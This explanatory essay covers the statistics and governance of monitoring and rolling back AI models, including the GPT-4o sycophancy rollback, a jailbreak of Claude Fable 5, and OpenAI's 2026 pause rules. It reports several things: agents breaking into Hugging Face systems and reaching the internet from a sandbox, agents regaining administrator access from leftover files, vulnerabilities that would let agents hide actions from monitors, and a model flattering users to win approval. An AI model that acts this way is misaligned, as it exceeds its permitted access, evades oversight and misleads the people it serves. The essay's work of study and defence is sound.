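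Two versions are harder to compare on live traffic because different users ask different questions. Kübler and colleagues calculate that when accuracy is near 50% and 10% of answers change between right and wrong, treating the two versions' scores as independent makes the variance five times as large. Detecting a 3-point drop would then take about 3,400 graded answers from each version, instead of 690 questions answered by both. If its privacy rules allow, a developer can avoid this by running recorded questions through both versions.

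### Faults that affect only a few requests

A severe fault can disappear into an average if it affects only a small share of traffic. As an illustration, suppose a fault reaches 0.8% of requests and lowers accuracy on them by 20 points. (The routing fault at Anthropic in August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but the 20 points are invented.) The average across all requests falls by

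0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points

If 10% of answers flip, detecting that drop needs about 240,000 questions, all sent through the same routing as users' requests.

Now suppose the developer tests the faulty server pool alone. The drop there is the full 20 points. If 30% of answers flip, made up of 25% losses and 5% gains, the formula gives

6.19 × 0.30 ÷ 0.20² ≈ 46

so about 50 questions would be enough. The formula is only approximate at so small a number. About 14 answers would flip, and because flips come in whole numbers, the exact test would need at least 11 losses among those 14. Ten losses would give a p-value of 0.09, above the 5% limit.

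The results of Kübler and colleagues include a real example of this dilution. One compressed model had 17 losses and four gains on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Across all six benchmarks it had 577 losses and 549 gains, for a p-value of 0.21. The two tests that examined each benchmark separately before combining the results gave p-values of about 0.01. Li found the same problem in a simulation where answers got worse on only one topic. When the fault was mild, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while separate monitors for each topic detected it in some runs.

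Running more tests produces more false alarms. If a developer tests 40 healthy server pools with a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect two false alarms each round. It can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the pools, which makes each test stricter. Kotawala calculates that this correction requires about 2.11 times as many questions for 40 two-sided comparisons. Even with three times as many, the developer in the illustration would need 150 questions per pool, or 6,000 in all, instead of 240,000. But dividing traffic by server pool helps only if the fault is concentrated in certain pools. A bug that affects only very long conversations on every server would remain diluted in each pool, and the developer would have to divide the traffic by conversation length to detect it.

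### When the grader changes

A score can also move because the grader changed. If the grader is a language model (a "judge"), its provider may update it without notice. Li measured how two changes to a judge affected scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing a Gemini judge with a newer Gemini model raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. Giving the original judge stricter instructions lowered most of them, by as much as 0.23. A developer who saw only the stricter judge's scores could easily conclude that its product had got worse and roll back a healthy version.

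Li's remedy is to have the current judge regularly re-grade a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. These answers never change, so a lasting shift in their grades must come from the judge. With 200 fixed answers and one re-graded for every five live answers, the method detected the new judge in all 60 runs on one data set and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 fixed answers and one re-graded for every 20 live answers, it detected the new judge in only four of 60 runs on each data set. The runs used simulated streams built from existing data sets, so the figures may differ on live traffic.

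### Rare events and alert fatigue

Some of the behaviour developers most want to catch is extremely rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company says such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and the model behaves badly in 100 of them. A detector catches 90% of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A second, more careful check with the same error rates then reviews every flagged conversation.

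| | Bad | Harmless | Total | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 81 | 100 | 181 | 45% |

The detector catches nine in ten bad conversations, but it also wrongly flags one in 100 harmless ones. Staff would have to read about 112 flags to find each real case. For half the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 11,000.

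A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false flags has good reason to expect the next one to be false, and may read it less carefully. Engineers call this alert fatigue. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* warns that a team cannot perfect precision, recall, detection time and reset time at once without being overwhelmed by alerts, most of which nobody can act on.

The detector is still far better than random sampling, because its 10,089 flagged conversations include 90 bad ones, while a random sample of the same size would include about one.

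Staff could also read only a random sample of the flags. If they read 500, they would find four or five real cases and could roughly estimate how many flags are real. They would leave most of the 90 bad conversations unread, so sampling is better for measuring a problem than for helping everyone it affects.

Severity levels help staff decide what to read first. A developer could follow Google's division between pages and tickets, sending a conversation that suggests immediate danger straight to a person and saving mild flattery for a weekly count. The number of false flags would stay the same, but fewer would interrupt anyone. A severe case that the software rates as mild would still wait in the queue.

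The second check does the most to raise the share of flags that are real, and it can be cheap. At the prices Li reports for short exchanges, a cheap judge would cost $195 for a million conversations, and checking its 10,089 flags with a stronger judge would add about $16. Using the stronger judge on every conversation would cost $1,560. However, the estimate of 181 confirmed flags is optimistic, because the second judge may wrongly flag the same harmless conversations as the first. If it wrongly confirmed 10% of them instead of 1%, only about 7% of the confirmed flags would be real.

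A second check also makes it easier to notice a change in the rate of bad conversations. Suppose the number of bad conversations doubles to 200. The detector's daily flags rise by 89, from 10,089 to 10,178, which is less than their chance variation of about 100. The flags confirmed by the second check rise from 181 to 262, about six times their chance variation. An alert based on confirmed flags would almost certainly detect the doubling, which an alert based on all flags would probably miss.

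Reviewing flagged conversations cannot find the ten bad ones that the detector missed in the original example, so Li's monitor also sends the stronger judge a random sample of ordinary traffic, regardless of the weaker judge's score. This can reveal a widespread problem that the weaker judge misses, but random sampling is a poor way to find rare cases.

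## How do metrics decide whether a model is rolled back?

After an alert, staff can revert the suspected change at once or wait until they know more. If they wait and the fault is real, it goes on doing harm. If they revert, they spend engineering time, interrupt users and lose whatever the new version did better. A developer can weigh these costs by reverting when

p × h × t > c

Here p is the chance that the fault is real, h is the harm it does per hour, t is the expected number of hours until staff know for certain, and c is the harm that reverting would do.

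Suppose three in ten alerts of a certain kind have turned out to be real faults, a fault does 10 units of harm an hour, and reverting does 20 units of harm. Waiting then does 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of harm an hour on average, so after about 6.7 hours it has done as much harm as reverting. If staff need 12 hours to find out whether the alert is real, they should revert, because waiting would do 36 units of harm on average. They should wait if they need only 4 hours, because that would do 12 units.

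This rule is a little too patient. A team that waits and then confirms the fault still has to revert, so it pays c on top of the harm. Waiting therefore costs p × (h × t + c) on average, and reverting now is cheaper when

p × h × t > (1 − p) × c

In the example, the right-hand side falls from 20 to 14, and the break-even point falls from 6.7 hours to 4.7. Waiting four hours is still slightly better.

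Monitoring supplies the numbers on the left. As with flagged conversations, the chance that a fault is real depends on how common faults are, so staff can't take it directly from a p-value. If 5% of releases have a serious fault, and a test flags 80% of those and 5% of the healthy ones, a flagged release has about a 46% chance of being faulty. Harm per hour depends on how many requests the fault reaches, and a developer can learn this by measuring slices of traffic. The waiting time depends partly on how fast staff can grade answers. A 690-question comparison takes about seven hours if a team grades 100 pairs of answers an hour, and half that if it grades 200. In the example, the faster team can wait for the result, but the slower team should revert.

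A very large potential harm justifies rolling back a model on slim evidence. If a fault would cause 10,000 units of harm an hour and has only a 1% chance of being real, waiting half an hour causes 50 units of harm on average.

### Deciding without a metric

Suppose instead that the developer has no metric for the behaviour and knows about it only from users' screenshots. One manager thinks the screenshots are unusual and puts the chance of a real fault at 10%. Another has seen something similar in her own conversations and puts it at 50%. The expected loss from waiting 12 hours is 12 units by the first manager's estimate and 60 by the second's, so they reach opposite decisions. More screenshots won't resolve the disagreement, because they don't show how many conversations went well. The benefits of the release probably do have metrics, such as usage, which may make the managers more likely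 to keep it.

Anthropic and the US government had a dispute of this kind over Claude Fable 5, which the company released on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

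Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but disputed how much harm it could do. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. It also argued that withdrawing the model would be very disruptive, since hundreds of millions of people had access to it. In terms of the formula, Anthropic thought h was close to zero and c was very large, and the government's letter gave no competing estimate.

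Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic wants to use the scores to decide how to respond. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. A common scale would give both sides the same measure of severity to argue about, but they would still have to agree on what score justifies withdrawing a model. Anthropic would also benefit from a scale that gives the Amazon jailbreak a low score.

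The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic worked closely with the government on the classifier but does not mention any numerical test that the government required it to pass.

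### What must exist before the fault

A team can roll back a model only if it still has an earlier version that runs. It needs that version's weights (the numbers that training produced), prompt, code and settings, and servers with room for them. Fable 5 had been public for three days and had no earlier version with stronger safeguards, so its users had to move to other Claude models.

The team also needs a log of which version handled each request. When Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026, their effects overlapped. A team without such a log would have to guess which change to undo, or undo all three and lose the benefits of the harmless ones. For agents, the log must also be safe from tampering. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI recommended write-once storage for agents' transcripts,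 so nobody can alter them later.

Logs also help staff find every running copy of a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then set out to shut down the family of research models mainly responsible. Staff reported stopping all of the family's workloads by 23 July, but they later found another saved version still handling a little traffic and shut it down on 29 July.

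Someone must have the authority to decide whether to roll back a model. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI promises to define who may pause an activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service. Who approves a restart matters as much as who can stop the system, because the engineers who want it back are not necessarily the best judges of whether it is safe.

Finally, staff need a quick and precise way to stop the system. The order on Fable 5 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. A switch that can turn off only the affected part of a service makes c smaller, so staff can reasonably act on weaker evidence. OpenAI is building tools that let staff halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task.

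### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted an explicit rule for severe alerts in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of OpenAI's monitoring system detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

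OpenAI requires this monitoring for evaluations that involve tools and for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The requirement covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading public model at the time. For Astra, a stronger model then in development, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

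A developer could instead require proof of harm before it stops anything. OpenAI staff did something closer to this on 27 June, when a security tool detected a program scanning the research network for ways into other machines. They traced the scanning to an evaluation of hacking skills, in which agents were using an internal software store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Under the August rule, if the alert had counted as severe, staff would have had to show that no real violation had occurred, not just explain where the activity came from, to keep the evaluation running.

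The better rule depends on how much harm a real fault does. Suppose a developer gets 100 severe alerts, of which 10 are real. Staff can clear 60 of the 90 false ones within half an hour, and each pause does 20 units of harm. If staff must prove harm before pausing the model, each real fault continues for six hours.

| Harm per hour from a real fault | Pause unless staff clear the alert in 30 minutes | Continue until staff prove harm |
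|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 40 pauses (800) + harm (50) = 850 | 10 pauses (200) + harm (600) = 800 |
| 200 units | 40 pauses (800) + harm (1,000) = 1,800 | 10 pauses (200) + harm (12,000) = 12,200 |

The two rules lead to about the same total harm for mild faults, but the 30-minute rule leads to far less for severe ones. They break even when a fault does about 11 units of harm an hour. If the monitor produced ten times as many false alerts and staff cleared the same proportion, the break-even point would rise to about 109. False alarms are therefore a good reason to limit the 30-minute rule to severe alerts and to improve the monitor, but a weak reason to demand proof when the possible harm is very large.

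Alert fatigue could also weaken the rule, especially if a pause would ruin an expensive experiment. The research team has the most to lose from a pause, and it is one of the three teams the system pages. The rule's strength depends largely on how strictly OpenAI interprets "conclusively".

OpenAI plans to sort alerts into more than two levels. Its technical report describes a framework, still in development, that will match each level of severity to a response. The triggers include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and circumvention of other companies' security controls. For RL training, the report distinguishes problems that must be contained immediately from those that engineers can correct during the run or before the next one.

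Users of a released model may also encounter a version of this approach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that, like the company's earlier trajectory monitor, can pause a task for the user to review. If the task came from another company's software, the monitor stops it instead. OpenAI admits that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Stopping one task is much less disruptive than withdrawing the model from everyone, so the monitor can act on weaker evidence.

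The rule had an early test on 20 September, when an agent in a training run found a way to reach the live internet, although it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether they should have stopped it. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Most of the delay therefore came after detection, and if the alert was of the most serious kind, the 30-minute rule called for a pause about two hours earlier.

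Part of the confusion may have come from the difference between an automatic pause and an instruction to staff. In August, OpenAI announced only that it expected its teams to pause the activity. Its technical report later that month said it was still working on automatic termination. In early September, Fortune (2026) described the new tools as triggering an automatic pause if nobody resolves an alert in time, and reported that Anthropic had built a similar tool. Nine days after the September incident, OpenAI's training guidelines recommended alerts that page a person and pause the run automatically.

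### The training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI also stopped much larger parts of its research twice that summer and autumn. In its August announcement, it said it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. One reason it gave was the Hugging Face incident, which it had begun to uncover on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts belonging to its research software. The other was an offline result. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework.

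During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring to more of them. It then restarted smaller training runs but held back the largest. That run resumed on 28 August, after the company had put new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI's conditions for resuming training concern finished work. It did not publish a number that a metric had to reach, so outsiders cannot check how close the decision was. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. Another company that followed this example would still have to work out when to resume training.

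The September pause had a clearer condition for ending. After stopping the run that had reached the internet, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap in its network controls was closed and had done more red-teaming. In red-teaming, people or AI agents attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

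OpenAI decided never to resume training the model that had caused the incident, even though its reward signal had already correctly penalised the behaviour. The company thus treated the model as too doubtful to keep training, without waiting to learn why the penalty had failed.

By November, OpenAI had moved more of these decisions earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. Stopping before release, as the company did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is less disruptive than withdrawing a model that people already use.

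### Confirming recovery

After a rollback, the developer should repeat the measurement that revealed the fault, using the same slice of traffic. If the rollback takes a day to reach every server, staff also need to separate requests by version, since a daily score would otherwise mix results from both versions.

Finding no further failures is convincing only if staff have checked enough answers. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of finding no failures among n randomly chosen answers is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ r. A developer therefore needs about 300 answers without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.01%.

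Developers may fix one fault without finding related ones. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the routes that agents had used to take over its internal software store, and on 7 July it restarted its hacking evaluations. The next day, agents reached the public internet through a different flaw in the same software. Anthropic's 99% figure for Fable 5 is similarly limited because it measures only how well the new classifier blocks one known technique. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards more broadly and, according to Anthropic, found them extremely strong.

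Before ending its September pause, OpenAI checked the known flaw and looked for unknown ones. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. The company fixed the weaknesses they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but harder routes may still exist.

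Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

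### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes what a model does next, but it cannot make leaked information private again. OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and copied some private data to public pages, and Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials. Files that agents leave behind can also help other agents. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code from the earlier attack in a shared storage area and used them to regain administrator access. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

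A developer can withdraw a model completely only while the developer controls every copy. OpenAI could move the research model involved in the July incident into restricted storage and stop work on other models derived from it. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the faulty version, even if the developer releases a corrected one.

Fixing a model also doesn't undo the effects of its earlier answers. A programmer who accepted bad code from an assistant still has that code, and a person who followed wrong medical advice may already have been harmed. Unless the developer can identify and contact these people, they may never learn that they relied on a faulty version.

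Some users may prefer the version that the developer removed because they have built their work around its habits or become attached to its manner. The rollback is a loss for them, which makes user reactions an unreliable test of recovery. If a developer rolls back a model because it flatters people, fewer thumbs up the following week could mean that the rollback worked.

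## Why did ChatGPT's launch metrics miss a flattering model?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, partly because people in a small trial had liked it. Four days after the rollout began, OpenAI started to withdraw it because it flattered people, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model pursuing human approval above everything else, for example by tailoring its answers to look good to the person judging them instead of making them better.

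According to OpenAI, besides paying compliments, the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. But OpenAI did not specifically measure sycophancy before a launch.

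### What OpenAI checked before the launch

OpenAI's review of the incident describes the checks that a new version went through at the time.

| Check | What it covered | Role in the decision | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | a proxy for usefulness | generally good |
| Expert spot checks | staff talked to the model and judged how it felt to use | advice | some testers found it slightly off |
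| Safety evaluations | mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | could block a launch | no problem reported |
| Hallucination and deception evaluations | false or misleading answers | mostly tracked progress | none reported |
| Small A/B test | thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | evidence for launching | users seemed to like it |

OpenAI also tested its most advanced models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and red-teamed them. It listed both under safety.

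The evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested whether someone with bad intentions could use the model to do harm. A flattering model could pass them, because the person it misleads is an ordinary user who asks for an honest opinion. None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but had not yet made that work part of its launch process.

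### How one bias could train the model and approve it

OpenAI shapes a model's manner in post-training, after the model has learned from a large body of text. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scores the model's answers using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and gives each signal a weight.

The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

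A small example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while the click signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer earns the higher reward when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

Training starts to favour flattery once w is greater than one third. A change that raises w from 0 to 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead, and so does a second change of the same size if engineers test it alone. Together, the two changes raise w to 0.4, which is above the threshold.

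OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It also suspected ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which made the flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Employees similarly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks in training for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years. If he is right, OpenAI started training the model to increase a quantity it had long monitored, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes.

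OpenAI then used thumbs-up clicks again as one of the measures in its A/B test. The review does not connect the two uses, but it is reasonable to infer that the same bias could both shape the model and approve it. Suppose users give a thumbs up to 60% of honest answers and 70% of flattering ones. The old version flatters in 10% of its answers and the new one in 40%. Their approval rates are then

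old version: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 70% = 61%

new version: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 70% = 64%

The new version wins by three points even though none of its answers are more useful. A larger test would only make the developer more certain of that gain.

The A/B test's other measures may have shared the bias. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between two answers. Those choices resemble the side-by-side preferences in the test, but the article does not tie the training to the April update specifically. The update also brought improvements unrelated to flattery, such as fresher data, which users may have liked. OpenAI has not published the test results, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from flattery.

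The timing of feedback probably made the problem worse. OpenAI said in its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A person whose weak business plan gets warm praise may click thumbs up that day and discover the plan's faults months later, which the feedback data won't show.

### The testers' objection

Only the least formal launch check, the hands-on trials that OpenAI's staff call "vibe checks", picked up the problem. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of some testers' impressions, even though its evaluations and A/B test both looked good. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

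Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported a more specific warning in *The New York Times*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the version was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, people at OpenAI had identified the problem before the launch.

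The testers could have measured their impression in an afternoon by reading 100 pairs of answers, one from each version, without knowing which version wrote which, and marking the more flattering answer in each pair. If the versions were equally flattering, the new one would have only about a 0.2% chance of getting 65 or more marks. Such a result would not have settled whether to launch, but it would have given managers a measurement of flattery to weigh against the measurement of approval.

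### Four days, and an old version that also flattered

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, a day after starting it, and spent the weekend watching early usage, user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday the problem was clear enough that OpenAI patched the prompt that night. The full rollback ran from Monday to Tuesday, slowed by the need to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier version back first. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), updated on Tuesday, cited chief executive Sam Altman's announcement that paying users would follow later that day.

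OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to explain even small updates and list their known limitations. Users who find ChatGPT oddly enthusiastic could then at least learn from the notice that the model has changed.

OpenAI replaced the April version, known internally as HH, with GG, a version from late March. It described GG as more balanced, but Altman had written publicly that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

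GG may have made HH harder to judge, because an A/B test measures the difference between two versions. If the old version already flatters people, the test understates how far the new one is from acceptable behaviour. There had been signs of trouble in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI's team for investigating conversations searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

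### What a test for flattery looks like

A direct metric for this fault is the share of answers in which the model agrees with or praises the user more than the facts justify. To measure it offline, a developer can write pairs of prompts that contain the same facts but put different pressure on the model. For example:

- **Neutral prompt:** "A stranger plans to leave a steady job and spend all her savings on a café that serves only soggy cereal. Is this a good plan?"
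- **Personal prompt:** "I plan to leave my steady job and spend all my savings on a café that serves only soggy cereal. I've never been so sure of anything. Is this a good plan?"

A good model might answer more gently when the plan is the user's, but it should reach the same verdict. If it calls the stranger's plan reckless and the user's plan brave, a human or model grader marks the pair of answers as sycophantic. The grader also has to check whether the verdict is right, because a model that praised both plans would look consistent.

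A developer would not need many pairs to find a large change. Suppose the old version fails 10% of the pairs and the new one 20%, and the result flips between versions on 16% of them. By the sample-size formula for paired tests, detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about

6.19 × 0.16 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 99 pairs

Tests for sycophancy existed well before the incident. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed one in 2022. OpenAI was already working on one and sped up that work after the rollback.

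OpenAI published the results in August in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document describing the model's tests and risks. To measure sycophancy offline, OpenAI sent each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad answer. Lower scores were better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before it answers 0.040. OpenAI also measured the faster model on live traffic in early A/B tests. In a random sample of answers, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% for paid users.

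The two measurements support each other, since the fall from 0.145 to 0.052 is a drop of 64%. OpenAI ran A/B tests in both April and August, but only in August could it grade the live answers for flattery as well as count how many people liked them. The published figures don't show how badly HH, the version OpenAI withdrew, would have scored, because the comparison used the most recent version of GPT-4o.

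OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training. This brings back part of the April problem, since a model may learn to satisfy the grader without becoming more honest. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but warns that training against one specific bad behaviour could produce flattery that people don't notice, which would be more dangerous. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some tests and graders out of training. OpenAI did not say in the card whether the grader that scored the final model was separate from the one used in training.

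### Usage as a measure of success

Thumbs-up clicks favoured HH, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tried it were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. In its review, OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" among its A/B measures but doesn't say what they showed for this update.

OpenAI began tracking usage closely in early 2023, when it hired an audience-measurement company to count how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues found this controversial and could not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. A spokesperson defended the metric, saying that people return to a product because it is useful.

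People often return to a chatbot because it is useful, but they can also return because it flatters them or because they have become dependent on it. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a rise in heavy use is poor evidence that users are doing well.

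Usage remained important to OpenAI after the incident. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the newer, safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An investigation by 42 state attorneys general may provide more evidence of how OpenAI weighs such goals. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the attorneys general demanded the company's records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects.

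### Did the new measures change a launch decision?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looked good. It also planned to give spot checks more weight and to let some volunteers try new versions before release.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) presents two more behaviour metrics. One tests for answers that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the other for bad answers to people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A model grades the answers, and the score is the share that doesn't break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

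| Release | Emotional reliance, previous → new | Mental health, previous → new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | 0.507 → 0.976 | 0.273 → 0.926 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 0.986 → 0.945 | 0.944 → 0.883 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | 0.952 → 0.992 | 1.000 → 0.985 |

Each row compares two models in the same round of testing, but scores from different rows are not comparable. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in October's results and 0.688 in November's. By March 2026, OpenAI had switched to simulated conversations, in which an artificial user responds to the model and every answer counts, not just the last one.

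GPT-5.1 Instant was the clearest test of OpenAI's promise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the share of answers that failed the emotional-reliance test rose from 1.4% to 5.5%, and the share that failed the mental-health test rose from 5.6% to 11.7%. Despite these declines in performance, which it called slight, OpenAI launched the model and said it would keep investigating.

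OpenAI also had A/B test results, which suggested with low statistical confidence that GPT-5.1 Instant was slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance. Bad answers of these kinds are so rare that a small trial contains few of them. If the old version gives them in 5 of every 10,000 conversations, a trial with 20,000 conversations per version would contain about 10 from the old version and about 15 from a new version that gave them 50% more often. The difference of 5 has a standard error of √(10 + 15) = 5, so it could easily be chance. Flattery was far easier to measure in live traffic, because it is common enough to appear in a modest random sample.

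The launch didn't necessarily break OpenAI's promise, which was to treat behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch, not to block every release that scored lower than the last. GPT-5.1 Instant still did much better than the August 2025 version. But OpenAI published no minimum score, so outsiders cannot know how low a model would have to score before the company held it back.

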